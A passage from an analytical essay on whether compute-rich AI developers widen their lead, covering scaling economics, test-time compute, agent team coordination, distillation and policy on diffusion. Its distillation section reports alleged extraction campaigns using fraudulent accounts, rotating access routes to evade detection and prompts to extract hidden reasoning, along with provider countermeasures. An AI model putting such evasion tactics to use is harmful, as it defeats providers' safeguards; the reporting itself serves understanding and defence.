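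Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. This is limited evidence of an economy of scale, because those companies also had more researchers, and a company with ten times the resources has an economy of scale only if it makes more than ten times as many discoveries. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of these discoveries may not have needed much compute.

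### When scarcity helps

The opposing argument is that a developer with little compute has to learn to use it well. DeepSeek, the usual example, developed *multi-head latent attention* (MLA), which compresses the information a model stores about a conversation. Each user then takes up less memory, so an operator can fit more users into a batch.

DeepSeek also developed *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a cheaper form of reinforcement learning. Developers often train a second model to predict how well the main model will do, so they can tell whether an answer was better than expected. GRPO avoids the cost of this second model by having the main model write several answers to the same question and comparing each answer's score with the group's average.

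Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its reasoning model R1, and speculates that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1, the first reasoning model. It also suggests that developers with little compute may be more willing to try risky ideas, since a failed run costs a frontier developer many times more.

These are good reasons to expect some efficient methods to come from smaller developers, but not to expect smaller developers to innovate faster overall. DeepSeek already knew that reasoning models worked because OpenAI had discovered it. A failed run may cost both companies the same *share* of their budgets, and a frontier developer can try a risky idea on a smaller model first. DeepSeek published MLA and GRPO, so its richer rivals can use them too.

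### What the gap is worth in months

The growth rates from the fixed-budget projection can be used to estimate roughly how far behind a tenfold compute gap puts a developer. If the frontier's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, it grows tenfold in ln 10 / ln 14 = 0.87 years, or about ten and a half months. A developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute and no other disadvantage should therefore be about that far behind.

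In 2026, most estimates put the leading open-weight models two to seven months behind. Lags of four and seven months correspond to gaps in effective compute of only 2.4-fold and 4.7-fold. Either developers with less compute have found ways to offset much of their disadvantage, for instance by copying, or the tenfold figure overstates it. The figure may well do so, because it measures total spending on compute, and the gap in training runs is smaller. Some open-weight models also look better on public benchmarks than they are.

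Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers hasn't changed much, but says it could widen in the next few years because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. If the gap grew from tenfold to thirtyfold, the lag would grow by about five months, by the same calculation.

### Algorithms that pay more at larger scale

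Gundlach and colleagues found that large training runs gain more from better algorithms. Their main evidence is a comparison between Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of language model. They trained models of different sizes and measured how much more compute an LSTM needed to match a Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The advantage of switching to Transformers therefore grew with the amount of compute.

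Most other innovations, including improvements to the Transformer after 2017 such as better ways of encoding word order, saved about the same percentage at every size the researchers tested. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient.

The researchers then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly the compute of notable models in 2023:

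- The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers multiplied efficiency by 352.
- A better balance between model size and data multiplied it by 3.7.
- Everything else multiplied it by 2.6.

Together, these make training about 3,360 times as efficient as in 2012, compared with perhaps 20 times for very small models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. The large developer's efficiency doubled almost 12 times and the small developer's a little over four times, or 37% as many.

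If the gain rises smoothly between those two sizes, a developer with ten times the compute gets about 2.3 times the gain from the same algorithms. To get the same results with LSTMs, the larger developer would have needed about 23 times as much compute as the smaller one.

Adding this 2.3 to a projection that already uses a scaling law for Transformers would be a mistake, because both developers now train Transformers and that law already includes the larger benefit of training them at scale. Efficiency gains also depend heavily on the reference model, as Gundlach and colleagues show with *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of their weights for each token. As training runs grow, the efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

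The finding does matter for a fixed-budget developer, as the earlier projections with slower algorithmic gains showed. That developer would also fall further behind if someone discovered another design whose advantage grows with scale. A developer with little compute might not recognise such a design, because in a small test it could show little benefit or even worsen performance.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The Transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. Those figures are also sensitive to how well the researchers tuned the LSTMs. The study doesn't test the effect of better data, which could benefit small developers more.

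*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) did measure the effect of data. Patel and Han trained small models using public methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. They suggest that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from both good and bad text. If so, some of the progress from data has favoured small developers, who could also download the datasets.

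Patel and Han found a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, well below the 2.8-fold in the $1,000 developer's projection. If that developer gained 1.57-fold a year while the frontier gained 2.8-fold, the gap in loss would be 0.24 in year 10 instead of 0.09. But their measurement comes from ten fairly easy tests and leaves out synthetic data and distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cautions that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten.

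### Spending more on each answer

A rich user can also let a model work longer on each problem. In June 2026, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured the effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave up to 12 frontier models larger token budgets than usual on seven benchmarks. On five of the benchmarks, they compared scores at the usual and larger budgets. The last column below shows each gain on a common scale.

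| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (work in a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | About 1 |
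| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The budget on TerminalBench rose by only 37%, and all six models' scores were still climbing at the limit, so the results are weak evidence that extra compute helps little. The evidence is much clearer on HealthBench, where 625 times as many tokens added only 0.3 points. On the two cyber benchmarks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on short tasks, as were three of five at 100 million tokens on a long simulated attack.

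The FrontierMath result is less certain than the others, because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

These results show diminishing returns rather than an economy of scale, because each additional point costs more than the last. At the prices AISI reported for Claude Opus, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens costs roughly $8. Many people could pay that for one important mathematics problem, but few could pay the roughly $8 million needed to do the same for a million problems.

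A larger budget is worth more to someone who can check the answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 15.5 points when the models were told whether each submission was correct, and 8.3 when they weren't. Splitting the same budget between ten independent attempts raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer from 42% to 61%, but that helps only if the user can tell which answer is correct. A software company with thorough automatic tests often can, while a patient who gets ten different diagnoses cannot.

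Newer models generally gained less from separate attempts and more from a single long attempt. They also did better than older models at large budgets, mostly because they could solve harder problems and were more reliable. Tests with a small budget may therefore increasingly understate what a rich user can do.

### The cost of coordination

Large organisations also have disadvantages. The best known, from Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book about software projects, is that communication gets harder as a team grows. A team of five has 10 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, while a team of 50 has 1,225.

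*Avalon-M1* (2026), a study of organisations made up of AI agents, uses a simple model of the time agents spend coordinating. If each channel of communication takes a fraction c of an agent's time, and all n agents talk to each other, each agent spends c(n − 1) of its time coordinating. In a hierarchy, the average is only 2c(n − 1)/n. If c is 1%, agents in an organisation of 50 spend 49% of their time coordinating when they all talk to each other, and about 2% on average in a hierarchy. A large organisation can therefore avoid much of this coordination time by using a hierarchy, though information may reach the right agent more slowly or not at all.

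The share of time that agents in *Avalon-M1* spent coordinating rose from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight, leaving each agent about a fifth less time for other work. Some of that coordination was useful, because coordinating prevents duplicated work and catches errors. Within each group of runs, organisations that barely coordinated or coordinated heavily did worse than average.

*When Agents Coordinate* (2026) reports a similar pattern for teams of coding agents. As teams grew from two agents to eight, the average number of messages an agent sent to each teammate fell from about three to 1.27. But each agent had seven teammates instead of one, so the number of messages it sent roughly tripled, and the team's total rose from about 6 to 71.

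Some work also can't be divided. If 20% of a project has to happen in a fixed order, even unlimited workers can't finish it more than five times as fast as one. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that teams of agents roughly follow computing laws of this kind when someone assigns their tasks in advance. In teams that organised themselves, agents also made conflicting changes, and faster agents had to wait for slower ones.

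Clear roles can reduce these losses. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that adding agents raised each agent's efficiency at first and later lowered it. It proposes countering the decline by giving agents specialised roles, restricting which agents can communicate with each other and having a coordinator combine the results.

### Do groups of agents beat single ones?

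If a thousand agents working together achieved more than a thousand times what one can, anyone who could afford them would have an economy of scale. The many studies that seem to show groups doing better often compare a group with a single answer from one agent, which uses far less compute.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies that compared groups of AI agents with single agents. In one study, a single agent was right 67% of the time on average, and five agents that debated their answers were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote of five separate answers, with no debate, was right 74.7% of the time. The group's apparent advantage came from having more attempts, and the debate made the result worse. Across the studies, groups trailed single-agent methods by an average of 4.2 percentage points when those methods also used repeated attempts or a similar budget.

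Other experiments with equal budgets had similar results. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents matched or beat groups on questions that require several connected facts when both used the same number of thinking tokens. They argue that passing on a summary can lose information but can't add any. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that a single agent tied with a team even when the team had two to three times as much compute.

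The kind of work makes a big difference, though. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 experiments with matched compute. The table shows how the teams' success rate on each task differed from a single agent's.

| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
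| Ordinary office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Software engineering | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, agents could study different sources at the same time and a coordinator could combine their findings. In Minecraft, making an object took a few steps in order, so dividing the job added messages but no useful work. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the full statistical model explained 37% of the variation in performance and two of the six benchmarks used just 20 problems per experiment.

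Teams may become more useful as tasks get longer. According to *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a single agent makes more mistakes as its record of past work grows, while a team loses some information each time one agent hands over to another. Dividing the work helps once the task is long enough for the single agent's mistakes to outweigh the losses from handovers. Tran and Kiela likewise expect groups to become competitive when a single agent can't make good use of everything in its context.

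These experiments may underrate large organisations for two reasons. First, in many of them, all the agents receive the same information, so they have nothing new to tell each other. In a real company, people in sales, research and law know different things. Second, the experiments compare accuracy for the same compute without accounting for the time taken. A company in a hurry may pay for a team that is less efficient but finishes in a day instead of a week.

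For most tasks, then, a large actor with a thousand agents probably does best by giving each one a separate job. It gets up to a thousand times as much done as a small user with one agent, but no more per dollar.

### Whether AI favours large or small organisations

AI could also change how well organisations of people work. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI may favour large firms. Economists have long thought that firms stop growing partly because coordination becomes too difficult. If AI agents make coordination much easier, a few large firms could each operate in many industries, replacing specialised firms.

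*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) predicts the opposite: teams will become smaller and more independent, because each person with AI agents produces more work that colleagues have to understand and fit together with their own. The paper suggests that five engineers with agents could match 50 without them.

A small calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that, without AI, each colleague takes up 1% of a person's working time. A team's output is greatest with about 50 people, who spend almost half their time coordinating and produce as much as 25 people working without interruption. Now suppose AI makes everyone ten times as productive:

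- If the burden of dealing with each colleague's work also grows tenfold, output is greatest with five or six people, who produce as much as 30 people did before.
- If AI handles the extra checking and the burden stays at 1%, the best size is still about 50, and the team produces as much as 255 people did before.

The best team size therefore depends on whether AI gets better at checking and combining work as fast as it gets better at producing it. Neither paper settles this with measurements of real firms, but *Avalon-M1* suggests that replacing people with agents doesn't remove the problem, since its agents also spent more of their time coordinating as their organisations grew.

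AI can also make it cheaper to deal with other firms. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that which firms benefit most depends on how quickly knowledge in an industry goes out of date. Large firms benefit more where knowledge lasts, because they can combine economies of scale with cheaper coordination. Specialists do better where it changes quickly, because customers can replace a poor supplier at once, while office politics and past investments may keep a failing team inside a large firm going for years.

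AI development changes quickly, which on this argument should favour specialists. But such a specialist succeeds by spreading the cost of constant retraining over many clients, so it might have only a few dozen employees and still depend on a very large number of customers.

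## Estimating how much small actors can learn from large ones

Diffusion narrows a gap only if small developers learn more from large ones than the large ones learn from them. For each way that knowledge spreads, Epoch AI therefore asks whether developers with a tenth of a leader's compute benefit much more than the leader does.

The answer depends on who can copy whom. Suppose a large developer discovers ten methods in a year and a small one discovers four, and each method makes training 10% more efficient. The gap between them in effective compute then changes as follows:

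| Who copies | Change in the gap over the year |
|---|---|
| Only the small developer | Narrows 1.5-fold |
| Both copy everything | None |
| Neither | Widens 1.8-fold |
| Only the large developer | Widens 2.6-fold |

When each developer copies all of the other's methods, new methods stop widening the gap, but the large developer keeps the lead from its extra compute. The last row is somewhat plausible because DeepSeek has published many of its methods, while OpenAI and Anthropic disclose little about how they train their models.

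Copying also takes time. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, a developer that gets every new method six months late always trains 1.7 times less efficiently than the frontier. If the delay is one month, the handicap is only about 9%.

### Reimplementing a breakthrough

Developers sometimes copy an advance before its inventor has published the details. When Google DeepMind showed how well AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, outsiders learned the outline of its design but not the exact architecture or training method. Within seven months, a small team of academics had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. Its predictions scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, about twice as far from a perfect score as AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute.

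Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic took about two weeks to reproduce the method. The two delays aren't quite comparable, because DeepSeek's is measured to a public release, and OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. But if the rumour is true, one of the fastest copiers was another rich company, and its copying did nothing to help small developers catch up.

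Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it. At the growth rates used earlier, the frontier's effective compute nearly doubles in that time.

Economists have measured similar spillovers in other industries. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. By a very crude extrapolation, a tenfold increase in those firms' spending would multiply the company's market value by 1.6 to 2. Market value isn't the same as compute efficiency, but the estimate gives little reason to think that spillovers can make up for a tenfold handicap.

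### Staff and released weights

Researchers who change jobs quickly spread knowledge that papers usually leave out, such as which experiments failed. This movement doesn't clearly favour small developers. Some researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral AI, a smaller French company, but others leave universities for large companies, and frontier companies often poach researchers from their rivals. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

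Released weights help small developers more directly, because they provide a finished model to adapt. In the data behind *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, 770 models on a public leaderboard come from 211 base models, so many developers had evidently adapted an existing model instead of training one from scratch. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that nearly 200 American start-ups have urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

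Better-funded companies can use the same weights. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its model Inkling.

Small developers also can't count on large ones to keep releasing open models. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, published an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but by early 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next models closed, at least at first. Baidu went the other way and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's success.

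### What distillation can transfer

To distil a model, called the teacher, a developer sends it many prompts and saves its answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. The developer then discards the bad answers and trains another model, the student, on the rest. The teacher can also write exercises for the student's reinforcement learning, or grade the student's attempts at them.

In early 2025, DeepSeek used its own model to collect about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, and trained smaller models on them, including several versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5. Epoch AI describes this as distillation in the strict sense, where the smaller models train on the teacher's probabilities. But DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on written examples, which outsiders could also collect from a closed model.

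| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME is a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, MATH is a broader set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest student model needs far less memory.

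The smallest student looks good on MATH, although it makes six times as many mistakes as R1. On AIME, its score is little more than a third of R1's. On GPQA, it scores only nine points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Training these students costs very little. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, so one pass through 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the largest student and 4 × 10¹⁹ for the smallest. At the price Gundlach and colleagues assume, this costs about $7,700 and $360, so the hypothetical $1,000 developer could afford to train the smallest. These figures leave out the cost of collecting the answers and of training R1 and Qwen2.5.

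How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. Without distillation, a developer would need several times as much compute for initial training to match the distilled models' scores on GPQA, and at least a hundred times as much to match their scores on MATH. The distilled models evidently learned competition mathematics much better than science.

Epoch AI looked for models that kept about 95% of the original model's performance across many tests. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation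 lets a developer get close to frontier performance across many tasks with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

A two- to fourfold saving would be enough to explain why the leading open-weight models trail by less than we would expect from a tenfold gap in training compute. Another possible explanation is that the compute gap is smaller than tenfold.

Distillation also has limits. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. OpenAI's mini models often do worse when they have to recall many facts, and developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks. A model that has to work in many different environments usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, so a developer with a good teacher still has to build those environments and pay for the training.

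### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China.

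| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens, at 10,000 per exchange | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Tool use, coding, operating computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion | Coding and tool use by agents |

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange. If that is about right, DeepSeek collected less than half as much text from Claude as it used to distil R1 into Qwen. That is probably too little to explain much of DeepSeek's progress, although US officials say DeepSeek used other companies' models too. MiniMax collected far more, and Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

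Anthropic says it noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours, so copying can begin almost as soon as a model is on sale.

Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and other data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check the records. The Reuters reporter Babu wrote in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that the three companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

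The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 through an internal platform that switched between several access routes to avoid detection. The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* adds that Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers. That suggests K3's training data included text from Claude, but Moonshot could have collected such text from the web.

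*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers said there was no good evidence of distillation and pointed to K3's technical innovations. The Chinese government also rejected the accusation, and its Ministry of Commerce added in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* that distillation is common in both countries.

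In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning about the copying of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). It names the three companies that Anthropic had accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu AI, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. Chen and Li report that the next day the ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US acted on them.

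On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation too (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI said that people it linked to Moonshot had used special prompts to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, the campaign allegedly began on 1 July, and OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests of one kind on 24 and 25 July and shut the campaign down by 28 July. OpenAI isn't sure that everyone involved belonged to the same group, and says nobody broke into its systems.

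The dates weaken some of these claims. Fable 5 came out in June, about a month before K3. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and probably took longer than a month to train, so Fable 5's answers could have influenced only the final stages. The burst of requests that OpenAI describes came after K3's release. The US agencies also say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out seven months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

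This suggests that the companies used distillation to improve models they had largely trained themselves, though it doesn't clear them. It also suggests that the agencies' claim about the "core" of the companies' strategy goes further than the public evidence.

### Secret methods and withheld models

Companies can slow diffusion by keeping their methods secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, estimates how much difference this makes by comparing 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. It finds that some developers consistently get better results than others, even after controlling for training compute and release date. Differences between developers explain 14% to 18% of the variation in performance.

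Over the same period, advances shared across the industry made training about 7.5 times as efficient. But among small models that reached a modest score, developers' own methods contributed about as much as shared advances. Mertens and colleagues conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

Their estimates are hard to apply to frontier companies. The estimates count teacher models as part of a developer's advantage, so a company that distilled someone else's model could appear to have good secret methods of its own. They estimate that OpenAI uses compute about ten times as efficiently as small developers and Anthropic about nine times, but both figures are so uncertain that neither rules out there being no advantage. The study also leaves out reasoning models.

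A company can also keep rivals from distilling its best model by withholding it or selling it only to selected customers. Keeping a model to itself for six months can delay distillation by about that long, but the company also loses six months of sales revenue, which it needs to pay for more compute. Governments can impose similar limits. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that the US used export controls to temporarily restrict all foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

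OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra widely, but the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. In September 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. A rival can therefore distil much of Astra's general programming ability but has more trouble copying its best hacking skills.

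These restrictions won't stop other developers from building such skills themselves. According to Ruberry, Anthropic has already warned that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 rivals Claude Mythos in hacking ability. Epoch AI's cyber index put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier, so the restrictions may delay other developers by months but probably not years.

Companies also try to make distillation harder. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) says the US agencies advise them to look for accounts that run day and night, limit the depth of reasoning they show, and quietly send suspected distillers to weaker models. A legitimate user, such as a university group that runs automated experiments overnight, might be mistaken for a distiller and get worse answers without knowing why.

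Since April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have used an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about attempts to copy their models. But Tom's Hardware points out that a determined developer can buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Those conversations took place on legitimate accounts, so the model's owner has little to detect.

### Should governments speed up diffusion or slow it down?

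Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Balance of power* (December 2025) that governments should require more diffusion. He says large organisations once couldn't take over everything because they were hard to coordinate and because their knowledge leaked out through departing staff and products that rivals could take apart. He thinks both limits have weakened, because automation lets a few people run a huge operation and a company can now offer a product to millions of people without allowing any of them to study or modify it.

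Buterin supports common technical standards, such as the EU's USB-C requirement for charging ports, and supports banning contracts that stop employees from joining competitors. He also suggests higher taxes on more proprietary products, and wants people to be free to build tools that work with a dominant company's product without the company's permission.

The best argument against mandatory sharing is that it would leave the frontier's main advantage in place. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes most frontier performance to compute rather than secret methods. If a leader's secret methods made it twice as efficient, publishing all of them would shorten a rival's lag by only about three months, while a tenfold compute gap accounts for ten and a half months. Companies would also have less reason to pay for research if they had to give away the results.

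A supporter of Buterin could reply that most people don't need a frontier model. Proprietary methods matter much more for small models, so sharing them could help thousands of small developers even if none caught up with OpenAI.

The case for slowing diffusion is that even a small share of users, if malicious, could cause a disaster, and each month of delay gives defenders more time to prepare. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems. If a developer then releases the weights of such a model, nobody can take them back.

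One could object that restrictions leave the most dangerous capabilities with a few companies and governments, which could also misuse them. Restrictions can also keep good tools from defenders, such as hospital security staff looking for flaws in their own network. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping distillation. That doesn't make its safety argument wrong, but the argument would be more convincing if independent tests showed that distilled models are easier to misuse.

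Buterin accepts that more diffusion would give more people access to dangerous tools. He proposes developing defensive technology and sharing it just as openly. This proposal is more persuasive for software than for biology, for the reasons Pilz and colleagues give.

Fogelson and colleagues suggest that the right policy may depend on whether a capability has a ceiling. If it does, restrictions mainly delay its spread, and lasting control would require cooperation among many developers or limits built into the hardware. If it doesn't, Buterin's worry about concentrated power is more serious.

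Governments can't easily apply one policy to dangerous capabilities and another to useful ones, because the same model often has both. An AI agent that can repair a large program can usually find ways to attack it too. Companies can partly separate the two by selling access to a closed model and restricting certain features, as OpenAI does with Astra. Small users then get most of the benefits, and far fewer people get the dangerous features. But Buterin would still object, because a few companies would control a technology that everyone else could use only on their terms.

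## Working out whether growth widens a lead

A developer that starts ahead, like the larger of the two savings accounts described earlier, can pull away, hold its lead or lose most of it, even if its staff, chips and methods are no better than its rivals'. The outcome depends on whether getting bigger raises or lowers a developer's percentage growth rate.

### One growth law with three outcomes

A single law covers all three cases:

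dS/dt = S^k

S is an actor's size, such as its economic output or the efficiency of its algorithms, and dS/dt is how much it adds per unit of time. Dividing both sides of dS/dt = S^k by S gives the percentage growth rate, S^(k−1). An actor ten times as large as its rival grows at the same percentage rate if k is 1, about 21% more slowly if k is 0.9, and ten times as fast if k is 2.

With k = 1, growth is exponential, and actors of size 100 and 1 keep that ratio forever.

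With k = 0.9, the tenth root of S rises by 0.1 in each unit of time. The large actor's tenth root starts at 1.58 and the small one's at 1. By t = 50 they are 6.58 and 6, which give sizes of about 153 million and 60 million. The ratio of their sizes has fallen from 100 to about 2.5, even though the difference, which was 99 at the start, has grown to about 93 million.

With k = 2, 1/S falls by 1 in each unit of time. An actor that starts at 1.1 reaches 110 by t = 0.9, while one that starts at 1 reaches 10, so the leader goes from 10% larger to 11 times as large. The lead was 22% at t = 0.5 and 83% at t = 0.8, so most of the widening came late. The leader's size goes to infinity shortly after t = 0.9, so any real process must stop following the law before then.

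| k | Ratio at the start | Ratio later | Lag throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 2.5 at t = 50 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 at any time | 4.6 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 11 at t = 0.9 | 0.09 |

In each of these cases, both actors move along the same curve, and the smaller one reaches each size a fixed time after the larger one. The ratio between their sizes can therefore shrink, stay the same or explode while the lag stays constant.

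The two actors converge at k = 0.9 only if the larger one's advantage is a head start. If the advantage is permanent, so that one actor always grows 10% faster than the other would at the same size, that actor ends up about 2.6 times as large even if they start level. Small developers usually have less compute every year, so a k below 1 would not by itself bring them level.

### Why k is hard to estimate

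In general, k shows how strongly growth responds to size: a 1% increase in S raises the amount added per year by k%. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains what goes into it when AI systems do AI research on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Two effects work against them. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and new ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. This gives

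k = 1 + λ − β

where λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. Then k is 1.2 if β is 0.4, but only 0.8 if β is 0.8. Whether a lead widens depends on which of the two is larger.

Near k = 1, a small error in estimating k can reverse the conclusion about whether a lead widens or narrows. Suppose two actors start with sizes of 100 and 1. By t = 5, the ratio between them is 27 if k is 0.9, 100 if k is 1, and about 660,000 if k is 1.1. Measurements of AI capabilities are much too noisy to distinguish these values of k reliably.

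The value of k also depends on the scale used to measure progress. If a chess program's underlying strength grows exponentially, k is 1 for its strength but 0 for its Elo rating, which is logarithmic and so rises in a straight line. The value can also change over time, so a k measured over the past two years may not hold for the next two.

The equation also assumes that each improvement starts helping with the next one immediately. In practice, a developer has to design, train and test a new model before it can contribute to research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this delay the *generation time*, and shows that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

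A lead can widen enormously without an infinite "explosion", so evidence against an explosion isn't evidence that rivals will keep up. Suppose each actor adds the square of its size in every round, which is the step-by-step version of k = 2. An actor that starts at 1 grows to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, while one that starts at 1.1 grows to 2.3, 7.6, 66 and about 4,440. The second actor starts 10% larger, but is 2.5 times as large after four rounds and 36 times as large after six.

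### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies this kind of growth to whole economies. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, so an economy eight times as large as another tends to stay eight times as large. Davidson thinks this could change after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes here to include the automation of physical labour. A country could then spend its output on more workers, in the form of AI systems and robots, which would produce more output and more workers.

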